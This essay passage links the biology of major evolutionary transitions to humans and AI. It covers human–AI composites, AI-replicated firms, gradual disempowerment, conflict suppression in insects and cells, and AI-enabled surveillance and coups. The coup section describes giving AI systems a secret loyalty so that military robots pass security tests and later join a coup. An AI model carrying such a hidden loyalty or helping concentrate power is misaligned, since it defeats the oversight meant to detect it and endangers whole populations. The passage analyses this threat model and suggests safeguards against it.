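Stearns's objection about migration matters less if groups differ mainly in culture. Waring and Wood argued in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021) that people increasingly inherit their adaptations through culture, and that this shift from genes to culture brings a shift from the individual to the group.

Their case begins with speed. For both genes and culture, they estimate the rate at which a trait changes as

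rate of change = *h*²*S* / *G*

where *h*² is the proportion of the variation that people inherit, *S* is the strength of selection and *G* is the time between receiving a trait and passing it on. If *h*² and *S* are equal, a practice that people pass on after one year changes 25 times as fast as a gene that they pass on after 25 years. Culture also keeps groups distinct when genes do not. Migrants can have children with the locals and adopt their language and customs, so that two populations mix genetically while their ways of life remain different.

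Waring and Wood propose measuring the shift to the group by the fraction of the variance in people's reproductive success that is due to their group. Suppose people in one society average four surviving children and people in another of equal size average two, with a variance of 1 within each society. The variance between the societies is also 1, so the group accounts for half of the total. If the averages were 3.5 and 2.5, the group would account for a fifth.

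This index is a useful measure of shared fate. But a high value could result from good soil instead of good institutions, and it would not show that societies reproduce. Customs can also spread without any society reproducing, as when a country copies its neighbour's schools. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod accept something like this conclusion and treat groups of traditions, such as those involved in hunting large game, as the units that evolve. Nejad Kourki objects that a hunting tradition is more like a trait than an organism.

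Waring and Wood argue in a later paper that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution (described in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*). That could well be true without societies becoming individuals.

### Three routes for humans and AI

Rainey rejects societies as candidates but thinks a person and an AI system could become one unit of selection fairly easily. People already reproduce, so the missing step is for their children to inherit the AI. In Rainey's 2023 scenario, a law requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their child's device. The child then inherits both the parents' genes and software that has learned from the parents. If some pairings of person and AI lead to more children than others, for example through advice about health or partners, selection acts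 on the pair. The law is a scaffold at first, but Rainey expects people and devices to become so dependent on each other that it would no longer be needed.

Rainey argues that AI differs from hammers, which people also inherit and improve, because an AI system learns from its user and responds at once. The user and the system can therefore adapt to each other quickly.

Timing is a more serious difficulty, because human generations take decades while companies replace their AI models within months or a few years. A child who inherited her parents' device would soon be using a model that neither parent had known, and so would every other child. Only the family's data and settings would last, unless the law also prevented updates.

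In 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg moved from personal devices to AI that spreads through whole cultures. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Hochberg is an external professor, they suggest that people shape AI while AI increasingly shapes what people think and do, until humans become components of something that AI coordinates. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds 2025), a blog post about their article, describes faster competition between combinations of culture and AI. McShea's objection applies here too, because a culture that uses AI may expand without having offspring. Rainey and Hochberg do not treat the outcome as fixed. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, it depends on how societies govern AI.

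Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) distinguishes three routes by what reproduces. "Autogenic" means the new component comes from within the lineage it joins, as AI comes from people. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, by contrast, came from outside. Contagious cancers show that a new lineage can start within an existing one. The cancer of Tasmanian devils began as a devil's own cells and now evolves separately.

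An AI system may persist without offspring. Its developers retrain it, each version keeps improvements from the last, and it influences which people prosper. Rainey puts today's large language models in this category. Such a system can act as a scaffold, but the combination of humans and AI still does not reproduce. It would come closer to reproducing if institutions allowed people to have children only while attached to a particular AI system.

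Alternatively, AI systems might copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with people. This would resemble an egalitarian transition, and the partners would need ways to limit conflict. People currently decide which models to copy and modify, so the models are more like domestic animals than wild ones.

The remaining route is for children to inherit AI from their parents, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. This already happens in part, since parents hand down phones, accounts and subscriptions. But no rule makes families do so reliably, and a child can easily choose a different system.

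None of these routes requires a collective mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats as a separate question what would make a human–AI composite think as one individual.

### Firms that copy their routines into AI

Firms may offer a quicker route than families because they do not have to wait for children to grow up. Firms vary and compete, but much of a firm's knowledge is in its employees' heads, which makes the firm hard to copy. Rainey imagines a business that has put its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision-making methods into a portable AI system. Someone could then create a similar business by installing the system elsewhere and hiring new people. Competition would then favour businesses that reliably produced others like themselves. Rainey expects that these businesses would select, train and keep employees according to how well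 the employees followed the AI's routines.

Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops the same idea for firms in which people and AI agents work as colleagues. Such firms would replicate when they had enough resources, and their members would gain advantages they could not get outside them. The analysis is preliminary and purely theoretical. It also does not independently support Rainey's, because Rainey credits Schönfeldt with ideas about how businesses could take on these properties.

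Fast-food chains already copy their routines through manuals and training. But head office controls the menu, and an outlet that discovers a better routine cannot pass it on to outlets of its own. The chain grows as an aspen clone does, by adding parts to itself rather than producing independent offspring. AI would make that kind of growth cheaper too, and an owner who can open a hundred branches has little reason to create a hundred independent competitors. Firms might reproduce more often against their owners' wishes, when employees leave with a copy of the system and start a rival.

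*When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, applies the usual three conditions for selection among wholes to human–AI systems. Honeybee colonies meet all three, but none of the human candidates does today.

| Candidate | Do they vary? | Do they reproduce? | Do offspring resemble parents? | Do members share a fate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
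| Honeybee colonies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost completely |
| Human societies | Yes | Seldom; they mostly grow | Partly, through culture | Partly; people can emigrate |
| A person with a personal AI | Yes, but many people use the same model | The person does; the AI does not | In genes and upbringing; only loosely in AI | Weakly; the person can switch |
| Firms that use AI | Yes | Seldom; they grow or others imitate them | Partly, where someone copies routines | Partly; employees can change jobs |

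Firms are the candidate to watch, since cheaper copying could change two of their answers within years. A family would need generations.

### Does disempowerment need a new unit of selection?

There is a good argument that it matters whether selection acts on human societies or on humans joined with AI. Sterile workers and cells that destroy themselves when signalled to evolved because selection acted on colonies and bodies, and by Williams's principle they could hardly have evolved otherwise. Firms and states that merely compete have no comparable history of selection. They consist of people who follow incentives, and when the incentives change, people can quit, organise or pass new laws.

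In simulations by Doulcier and colleagues, communities were selected for being purple. After that selection stopped, only those that had evolved their own form of inheritance stayed close to purple for long. By analogy, a loss of human influence that depended on outside competition might be shallow and easy to reverse. Nejad Kourki warns that if biologists loosen the idea of a transition until it fits any complex society, the idea no longer explains why parts lose their independence.

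But the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment requires only that institutions that rely less on people displace those that rely on them more, which can happen through growth without reproduction. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that AI-run firms produce a tenth of an economy's output and grow by 10 per cent a year, while human-run firms grow by 2 per cent. After 29 years, the AI-run firms produce about half the output without any firm reproducing. If 5 per cent of the remaining human-run business also switches to AI each year, in imitation of the faster-growing firms, AI-run firms reach half in about eight years.

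AI-run firms can spread even if they are copied poorly. Suppose nobody imitates them and 2 per cent of their business returns to human control every year. Their share still rises, levelling off at about 73 per cent. They would fail to spread only if more than about 7 per cent returned each year.

McShea's point about growth does not rule this out. Growth produces a circulatory system slowly because each improvement has to arise by chance. But engineers design AI systems deliberately, and managers choose to adopt them. Competition only has to spread the decision to use them, and that decision is far simpler than an organ and much easier to copy.

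Waring and Wood point out that the first farming societies had worse health and nutrition than the foragers before them, yet organised and well-armed agricultural states spread over most of the world. Competition among groups can therefore make a way of life common even when it is bad for the people who live it. The spread of farming is only a partial precedent, because early farmers had more children than foragers, so farming did not reduce their evolutionary fitness, and because agricultural states depended on their farmers.

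The weak point in this case is the assumption that firms and states gain by removing people. If human oversight prevents expensive mistakes, firms that keep it may grow faster. A government could also remove the advantage of firms without oversight by requiring it everywhere, though it might hesitate if it feared a rival state. Disempowerment can also happen without competition, since a ruler with no rivals could replace officials and soldiers with AI to avoid depending on them.

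People could lose influence without becoming parts of a new evolutionary individual, so doubts that such an individual would form are not reassuring in themselves. A transition would be a somewhat different fate, because Rainey's composites would still need their human components, while the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear would not. The argument that disempowerment requires a new unit of selection is stronger when the loss of influence is meant to be lasting. Competition can explain why firms and states stop relying on people, but not why people could not reverse the change once they saw its harm. A lasting loss would need a further cause, such as a state that could suppress resistance or a population that had forgotten how to manage without AI.

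## How conflict among parts is suppressed

Biological transitions also last only if something keeps the parts from working against the whole. A part that takes more than its share benefits immediately, while most of the loss falls on the other parts. For example, a mitochondrion that used its energy to copy itself could outnumber its neighbours, even as the cell ran short of energy. Conflict suppression is any arrangement that stops parts from gaining in this way.

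### What selfishness costs a group

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, studied the problem with a simple model. Let *z* be one member's selfishness and *Z* the average in its group. Without any policing, the member's fitness is

fitness = (*z*/*Z*)(1 − *Z*)

How much a member gets depends on its share of what the group produces and on how much the group produces. In a large group where everyone's selfishness is 0.2, each member gets 0.8. A mutant with a selfishness of 0.3 gets 1.2, because it takes 1.5 times as much as the others and hardly affects the total.

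Relatedness (*r*) limits selfishness because relatives tend to carry the same genes. If a gene makes its carrier slightly more selfish, the group's average selfishness (*z*) rises by *r* times as much. For each unit of extra selfishness, the carrier's share grows by the proportion (1 − *r*)/*z*, while the group's output shrinks by the proportion *r*/(1 − *z*). These effects cancel out when *z* = 1 − *r*, so selfishness settles at that level and the group produces only a fraction *r* of what it could. Groups of clones therefore lose no output, and groups with a relatedness of 0.5 lose half. Ten strangers lose nine tenths, because Frank counts each member as part of its own group, which gives them a relatedness of 0.1.

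Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, restates the full model, in which members can police one another. If a member invests *a* in policing and the group's average investment is *A*, then

fitness = (1 − *ca* − *dz*) × [*A* + (1 − *A*)*z*/*Z*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*]

The first factor is what the member has left after the losses from policing (*c*) and competing (*d*). In the second, policing divides a fraction *A* of the output equally and leaves the rest open to competition. In the third, policing reduces the damage from selfishness by the same fraction. With complete policing (*A* = 1), selfishness brings no gain and wastes no output.

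If competing carries no direct penalty for the individual, policing can spread from initial absence when relatedness, *r*, is below 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.3, policing spreads at a relatedness of 0.5, where selfishness wastes half the output, but not at 0.8, where it wastes a fifth. In this model, policing matters most at low relatedness because there is more wasted output to recover.

That conclusion depends on how much fitness a member loses by policing. In Frank's formula the loss is a fraction of the member's fitness, so it is small in a group that produces little. In *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* (2010), El Mouden, West and Gardner relaxed this assumption and found that selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. For example, if the loss is a fixed amount *c*, policing spreads only if *c* < *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is relatedness. When *c* is 0.2, *r* must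 be between about 0.28 and 0.72. Policing doesn't spread among close relatives because they have little selfishness to suppress, or among strangers because they get back too little of what their policing adds to the group.

Policing can also make members compete harder, since part of their effort goes into evading it. According to Frank, competition this intense could ruin the group if policing suddenly stopped. Frank also found that strong members do most of the policing, because it takes a smaller fraction of their resources. Small differences in strength are enough for weaker members to stop policing altogether.

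### Fair shares for genes and mitochondria

Most animals and plants have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. In meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, each copy normally has an equal chance of being passed on. A meiotic driver is a gene that gets passed on more than half the time, for example by killing sperm that lack it, so it can spread even if it harms the organism.

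Genes elsewhere in the genome help keep meiosis fair. A driver often brings harmful genes with it, so a gene that suppresses the driver tends to end up in healthier offspring. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament that stops a few members from profiting at everyone's expense. When meiosis is fair, a chromosome can't gain at its partner's expense, so it can leave more copies only if the whole organism has more offspring.

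Suppression is never finished, because new selfish genes keep appearing. Transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome, make up about half of human DNA. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) reports that American fruit flies evolved a way to silence one transposon, the P element, in less than 40 years.

If an egg and a sperm both passed on mitochondria, unrelated lineages would share a cell, and the fastest to multiply could spread even if it supplied less energy. In most species only one parent passes them on, usually the mother in animals. Genes in the cell's nucleus block inheritance from the other parent, whose mitochondria leave no descendants. The remaining mitochondria are close relatives, so selection favours more restraint among them.

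Biologists are not certain that inheriting mitochondria from only one parent evolved to prevent conflict. Frank reports Rolf Hoekstra's objection that a cell gains nothing immediately by excluding one parent's mitochondria, because mitochondria take generations to evolve restraint. Keeping out parasites would have brought a quicker benefit. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* provides some evidence for the conflict explanation. One of its two mating types passes on the mitochondria and the other the chloroplasts, and the cell eliminates the unwanted organelles at different times and by different means. Ågren and colleagues suggest that mitochondria and chloroplasts each became selfish and that the alga evolved a separate remedy for each.

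Inheritance from one parent also creates a new conflict. Mitochondria that pass only through seeds gain nothing from pollen, and in some plants they carry genes that make the plant male-sterile. Nuclear genes that restore pollen production then evolve. When these restorer genes work well, the conflict is almost invisible. Male sterility is rare in wild populations of the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*, but it appears when botanists cross the plant with a related species, because the suppression fails in some hybrids.

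### Germ lines and cancer

Buss saw the early separation of an animal's germ line as a form of policing, because it leaves the other cells no way into the next generation. Maynard Smith replied that an animal's cells are already nearly identical genetically because they descend from a single cell, so relatedness alone should restrain them.

Buss and his critics disagreed mainly about how often selfish mutations arise within one lifetime. Inglis, Ryu and colleagues note in *Does High Relatedness Promote Cheater‐Free Multicellularity in Synthetic Lifecycles?* that cheats can arise even among genetically identical cells, which supports Buss. But separating the germ line early is not the only way to limit selfish cells. Plants rarely do it, yet they seem to suffer fewer harmful cancers than animals, perhaps because rigid walls hold their cells in place.

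Separating the germ line from the rest of the body may not have been the first way animals suppressed conflict among their cells. Frank describes a proposal by Neil Blackstone and Ellison that the earliest animals did without this separation because controls inherited from the mother limited cell division in the embryo. On this view, separation became useful when larger animals evolved cells that could keep dividing indefinitely.

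Controls on cell division restrain cells in the rest of the body. A cell with damaged DNA often destroys itself, which Ågren and colleagues count as enforcement by the cell on itself. Other potential cancer cells mature into types that cannot divide. Tissues push some out, and the immune system kills others.

Cancer is a failure of these controls, and its rarity in large animals suggests how effective they can be. Humans are bigger than mice and live longer, so their cells divide many more times, yet the two species get cancer at roughly the same rate. Leonard Nunney suggested that larger and longer-lived animals evolve stricter controls. Elephants, which die of cancer less often than humans do, fit this explanation. They have multiple copies of the tumour-suppressing gene *TP53*, where humans have one, and their cells are much more likely than human cells to self-destruct after DNA damage.

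Tasmanian devils have a contagious cancer that their immune systems often fail to reject, because the devils vary little in the genes that help the body recognise foreign tissue, including another devil's tumour cells. The devils now seem to be evolving resistance.

### Worker policing

In insect colonies, workers often police one another's reproduction. The evolutionary incentive to do so depends on how many males the queen has mated with. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, her brothers, is always 0.25. Her relatedness to other workers' sons, her nephews, is 0.375 if the queen mated once, 0.25 if she mated equally with two males and only about 0.15 if she mated with ten. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so workers are more closely related to their brothers than to their nephews, and selection favours workers that destroy one another's eggs.

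In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers distinguish between male eggs laid by workers and those laid by the queen. After 24 hours in 20 colonies, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. Although more than half of the queen-laid eggs had also disappeared, a queen-laid egg was about 67 times as likely to survive as a worker-laid one.

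*When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) calls it *acquiescence* when workers evolve to stop laying eggs that would not survive. If this happens, fewer workers should try to reproduce in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested the prediction in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* with data on nine wasps and the honeybee. They measured policing by how much less often worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid eggs. They also dissected workers, or used earlier dissections, to see how many had active ovaries. Five of the ten species show the range:

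| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

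Across all ten species, those with more effective policing tended to have fewer reproductive workers, and the correlation was very strong (−0.94). It remained strong after Wenseleers and Ratnieks accounted for the resemblance between related species. More workers reproduced in species where workers were closer relatives, which is the opposite of what we would expect if workers were restraining themselves voluntarily.

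Colonies that have lost their queen help to explain this. Policing stops in them, and there, as kinship theory predicts, closer relatives do show more restraint. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers should lay eggs in a large colony without policing. If *r* is the relatedness among workers, their result simplifies to

proportion of workers laying eggs = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

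The predicted figure is 14 per cent when the queen has mated once, 33 per cent when she has mated twice and 54 per cent when she has mated ten times. In honeybee colonies without a queen, the actual figure is 36 per cent, which is well below the predicted 54 but about 500 times the figure in colonies with a queen.

Comparing colonies with and without a queen does not isolate the effect of policing. A colony without a queen will soon die, so its workers also have less to gain by working. Policing seems to deter workers from laying eggs only when it is almost perfect. In the four species where policing was at least 98 per cent effective, fewer than 3 per cent of workers had active ovaries, compared with 6 to 32 per cent in the others. Among Saxon wasps, losing the queen barely changed the share of workers with active ovaries, even though policing had been killing most of the workers' eggs.

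Relatedness only partly explains why workers police each other's reproduction. Hornet queens usually mate once, so a worker is more closely related to her nephews than to her brothers, yet hornet workers destroy nearly all worker-laid eggs. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) argues that policing also evolves because it makes colonies more efficient. Workers that lay eggs spend less time working and may produce more eggs than the colony can rear. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite an analysis of over 100 species in which policing was more common where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, but accept that much of the variation is unexplained.

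Worker ants also police one another by destroying worker-laid eggs, and in at least one species they partly learn which eggs to destroy. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* describes an experiment in which researchers gave groups of workers eggs from other workers, eggs from queens or no eggs. At the start, no more than 4 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived for a day in any group. After nine weeks, 77 per cent survived among ants that had been given worker-laid eggs, compared with 24 per cent among those given queen-laid eggs and 18 per cent among those given none. Policing can therefore weaken when workers become familiar with worker-laid eggs.

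Honeybee workers also suppress conflict by controlling which larvae become queens. A larva can develop into a queen only if workers raise her in a special cell and feed her enough royal jelly. Only about 0.01 per cent of females become queens, while Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that roughly half would if larvae controlled their own development. In *Melipona* bees, whose queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, up to a fifth of females become queens, and the workers promptly kill the surplus.

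### Whether enforcement or relatedness comes first

Biologists agree that enforcement is widespread but disagree about whether it causes transitions or mainly protects them afterwards. Ågren and colleagues argue that it is central at every level of life. They modelled systems ranging from early genes to plants and pollinators, and in each they found conditions under which enforcement evolved. In the model of early genes, sharing a cell did not produce much cooperation by itself, but it favoured genes that suppressed selfish neighbours, and cooperation then increased. They also point out that kinship cannot explain cooperation between unrelated species, where one partner may impose sanctions on the other.

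The opposing view is that close relatedness removes most of the conflict before enforcement is needed. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, argued that permanently sterile castes have arisen only in families whose parents mated for life. Boomsma's argument starts from Hamilton's rule, which in this case says that helping to raise siblings spreads when

*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring)

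Here *b* is the number of extra siblings that a helper raises and *c* the number of offspring she gives up. If her parents are monogamous for life, her average relatedness to both siblings and offspring is 0.5, so relatedness cancels out and helping spreads whenever *b* is greater than *c*. A slight but lasting advantage in raising siblings is then enough. If her mother takes new mates, later siblings may be half-siblings and the advantage has to be larger.

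The history of mating in insects supports Boomsma's argument. Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues compared 267 species of bees, wasps and ants in *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality*. In all eight lineages that had evolved colonies independently, the ancestral females mated with one male, and mating with several males evolved later. But Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* reports that the biologist E. O. Wilson objected that the analysis left out many lineages that never formed colonies. If monogamy was common among those too, it might be necessary for colonies to evolve without doing much to cause them.

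*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) partly avoids this problem for cells, because its comparison includes species that had not completed the transition. Species with clonal groups, which grow from one cell, were more likely to have become permanently multicellular than species whose groups may mix lineages. They also had more types of cell and were more likely to have sterile cells. In a talk, Fisher (2013) compared clonality with the role of monogamy in Boomsma's work, since in both cases helping relatives passes on a part's genes as effectively as reproducing would.

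The evidence favours the view that in fraternal transitions, high relatedness came before enforcement. Even the main advocates of enforcement largely accept this order. Ågren and colleagues agree that permanent multicellularity has evolved only in clonal groups and distinct worker castes only under monogamy, and Wenseleers and Ratnieks think high relatedness was probably necessary for workers to evolve. Relatedness in honeybee colonies fell later, when queens began to mate with many males, and policing now prevents the conflict that this would otherwise cause. El Mouden and colleagues found that policing is easier to maintain than to start, which also fits this order.

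Relatedness cannot be what first suppressed conflict in egalitarian transitions, because the partners were never relatives. Enforcement is a more plausible explanation there, although partners that pass to the next generation together also succeed or fail together. Relatedness and enforcement can also combine. When a cell excludes one parent's mitochondria, it enforces a rule that reduces conflict partly by making the remaining mitochondria more closely related.

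Part of the disagreement is about how to define enforcement. Ågren and colleagues define it as any action that evolves, at least in part, to reduce selfish behaviour within an alliance. Their examples include a bee destroying an egg, a cell destroying itself and a bumblebee leaving a flower that has too little nectar. Engelhardt and Taborsky objected that such a broad definition does not help explain how cooperation evolves. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected this criticism in their reply. The objection has some force, because a cell's self-destruction evolved through kinship with the rest of the body, and calling it enforcement makes kinship and enforcement look like more separate explanations than they are.

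### What suppressed parts still pass on

Most suppressed parts still pass on their genes through relatives, as a liver cell does through the body's eggs or sperm. A honeybee worker that never lays an egg helps raise her brothers and, when the colony is about to divide, sisters that will become queens. The mitochondria in a male animal die with him, but his sisters inherited the same kind from their mother and can pass them on.

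Suppression is easier to maintain when the parts are related. A worker bee whose eggs are almost always destroyed by other workers can still pass on her genes by helping to raise relatives, so selection favours working over repeated attempts to lay eggs that escape destruction. Parts with no relatives in the group cannot pass on their genes this way. In South Africa, some worker bees of the Cape subspecies enter the colonies of another subspecies and lay eggs that the resident workers fail to destroy, perhaps because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. The Cape workers are unrelated to the colony's own brood, so helping to raise it would not pass on their genes. As the intruders multiply, the colony can collapse, and beekeepers have lost whole apiaries this way.

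## Whether AI gives states and firms the means to suppress human resistance

Like the Cape bees, people who resist a government or an employer would do little for their relatives by giving up. Rulers and owners therefore have to pay, persuade or frighten people into cooperating, and so far they have needed help from many other people, who can refuse. If AI made those helpers unnecessary, people who had lost influence would find it much harder to win it back.

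### Who has to cooperate

In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and installed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as head of the German government. Senior civil servants would not take his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off the city's electricity and water. Kapp gave up after four days.

Any ruler depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. Officials have to carry out the ruler's orders, and they use their own judgement when they do. Their pay comes mostly from taxes on other people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues note that tax collection relies on widespread willingness to pay rather than constant force. If people stop working or paying, the ruler can send police or soldiers. But the police and soldiers come from the same population, and if that population suffers too much, they may overthrow the government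 or stand aside while someone else does. Employers depend on their workers in a similar way, but they have no soldiers, so their harshest penalty is usually dismissal.

This dependence does not always protect the public. Kapp's rebels could take Berlin because army commanders had refused to fire on them. The argument for gradual disempowerment requires only the weaker claim that rulers who depend on many people have to keep many people reasonably content.

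### What AI could replace

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI both to replace the people who might refuse and to make refusal easier to detect and punish. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, software could replace officials, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Rulers would have reasons to prefer this arrangement, since AI systems that stay under control do not take bribes, build a following or object on grounds of conscience. Governments would also fear falling behind rival states that had already automated.

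Automating detection alone changes less than automating enforcement too. A camera can identify a protester, but someone still has to arrest her. Excellent surveillance therefore reduces the number of human police a ruler needs, while reliable robot police could let the ruler do without them.

Such a ruler would have to trust whoever built the robots and could update them. Depending on these few people instead of many would be safer for the ruler only if the few were loyal, and it would not help the rest of the population.

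### What oil revenue shows

Rentier states offer some evidence of what happens when rulers need taxpayers less. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after adjusting for income. One likely reason was that oil money paid for stronger security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may have differed from those without it long before anyone drilled, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s. Before then, foreign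 companies had kept much of the profit, but many governments later took over the industry.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI revenue depends on who receives it. A government that owned or heavily taxed AI companies might resemble an oil state. A government that failed to tax them would still need its citizens' taxes, or would have to bargain with the companies. Researchers still dispute how much oil affects democracy.

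### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful test of whether AI suppresses resistance uses data from before the spread of chatbots. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) counted 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database that software compiles from news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as threats to boycott. They compared these episodes with local police purchases of facial-recognition systems, which they found among nearly three million government contracts.

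Police responded to unrest by buying more of the technology. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Police bought the most technology where they had the most trouble, which made it harder to establish whether the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because on days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped to predict whether it would also break out in a given prefecture. Where police had an average amount of facial-recognition technology, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest-prone weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more of the technology, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter smaller.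 A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect by at least half.

Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect modern or well-run local government. But the purchases were not random, and some other policy that accompanied them could explain part of the effect. The main estimate is also imprecise, and in some versions it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The researchers do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

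Their findings about police jobs are the most relevant to how much rulers depend on people. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The state still needed police, but fewer of them had to face a crowd. The purchases also improved the technology. Companies that won a first police contract after a period of unrest were producing about ten more software products two years later, many of them for commercial customers.

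Language models have since made other parts of surveillance cheaper. Reading thousands of posts once took a large staff, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that users OpenAI later banned had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media, analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights, and draft promotional material about sending the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. These cases show that people try to use chatbots for surveillance, but not that the attempts reduced protest.

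Employers have used prediction too. Business Insider reported in 2020 that the American grocery chain Whole Foods scored its shops on how likely their workers were to form a union. A company that knows where a union might form could prevent a dispute by improving conditions there or by sending in managers early to suppress it.

### Where surveillance fell short

In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against lockdowns, some holding blank sheets of paper to avoid writing anything censors could forbid. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks but also detained some protesters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses the episode to argue that surveillance cannot give rulers the control they hope for.

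Anastasopoulos and Lian's main argument is that better AI cannot remove a dilemma that arises because serious resisters are rare. If ten people in a million are planning serious resistance, a system that classifies 99 per cent of people correctly will probably find all or nearly all of them, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Police will anger the public if they pursue everyone flagged, but they will miss real opponents if they raise the threshold for flagging people.

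AI could greatly reduce the number of innocent people flagged, though. In a population of one million, a system that was wrong about one person in 10,000 would flag about 100 innocent people. A small office could check that many, and AI could do much of the checking. A government may also not care whether it harms innocent people. In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities have combined phone tracking, biometric data and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population.

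Two of their other points are harder to answer. People who know what the system looks for change their behaviour, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials adjust figures to please their superiors, so the system is trained on false data.

Iran's government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it, and the cameras did not prevent millions of people from joining an uprising in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. It still depended on men who were willing to shoot. Governments have long used foreign fighters to reduce the risk that soldiers will refuse, since foreigners are less likely to have relatives in the crowd. Robot soldiers might one day reduce that risk further.

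Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has continued to rise as surveillance has grown. This is compatible with the results on facial recognition, since other causes can increase unrest even while the technology suppresses some of it. They also stress that Chinese surveillance works alongside neighbourhood committees and local officials whom the Communist Party recruited over decades. They see more danger in countries without such a network, where a government can now buy a ready-made system that it could never have built. The next surveillance state may therefore depend less on human cooperation than China did.

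### Coups that need few people

Police who use facial recognition can still refuse to make arrests. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen if future AI systems became capable enough to replace the police. No such coup has taken place.

A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed one person. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every security test and later took part in a coup. A small group might also have sole access to AI that far surpassed humans at designing weapons, planning or hacking. In each case, the plotters would need far fewer willing people than Kapp did.

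A coup is sudden and deliberate, but gradual changes could make one possible. An army might automate its supply lines to save money and its patrols to save lives, then find years later that a few people could command most of its force.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose some ways to replace the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse orders. Governments could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, have outsiders search it for secret loyalties, and buy it from several companies so that no single one controlled it all. An AI system that reliably refused to fire on peaceful crowds might protect them better than frightened conscripts would. But the people who decide which orders the AI may refuse would often be the same people its refusals were meant to restrain.

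### Policing without a shared stake

Even perfect surveillance would differ from the policing in a beehive, because its operators choose whom it restrains. No worker bee decides whose eggs the others may destroy, and fair meiosis similarly restrains even the strongest genes. During the pandemic, Chinese health apps showed a coloured code that determined where a person could go. When people who had lost access to their savings planned to protest in Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from travelling, a power the savers did not have over the officials.

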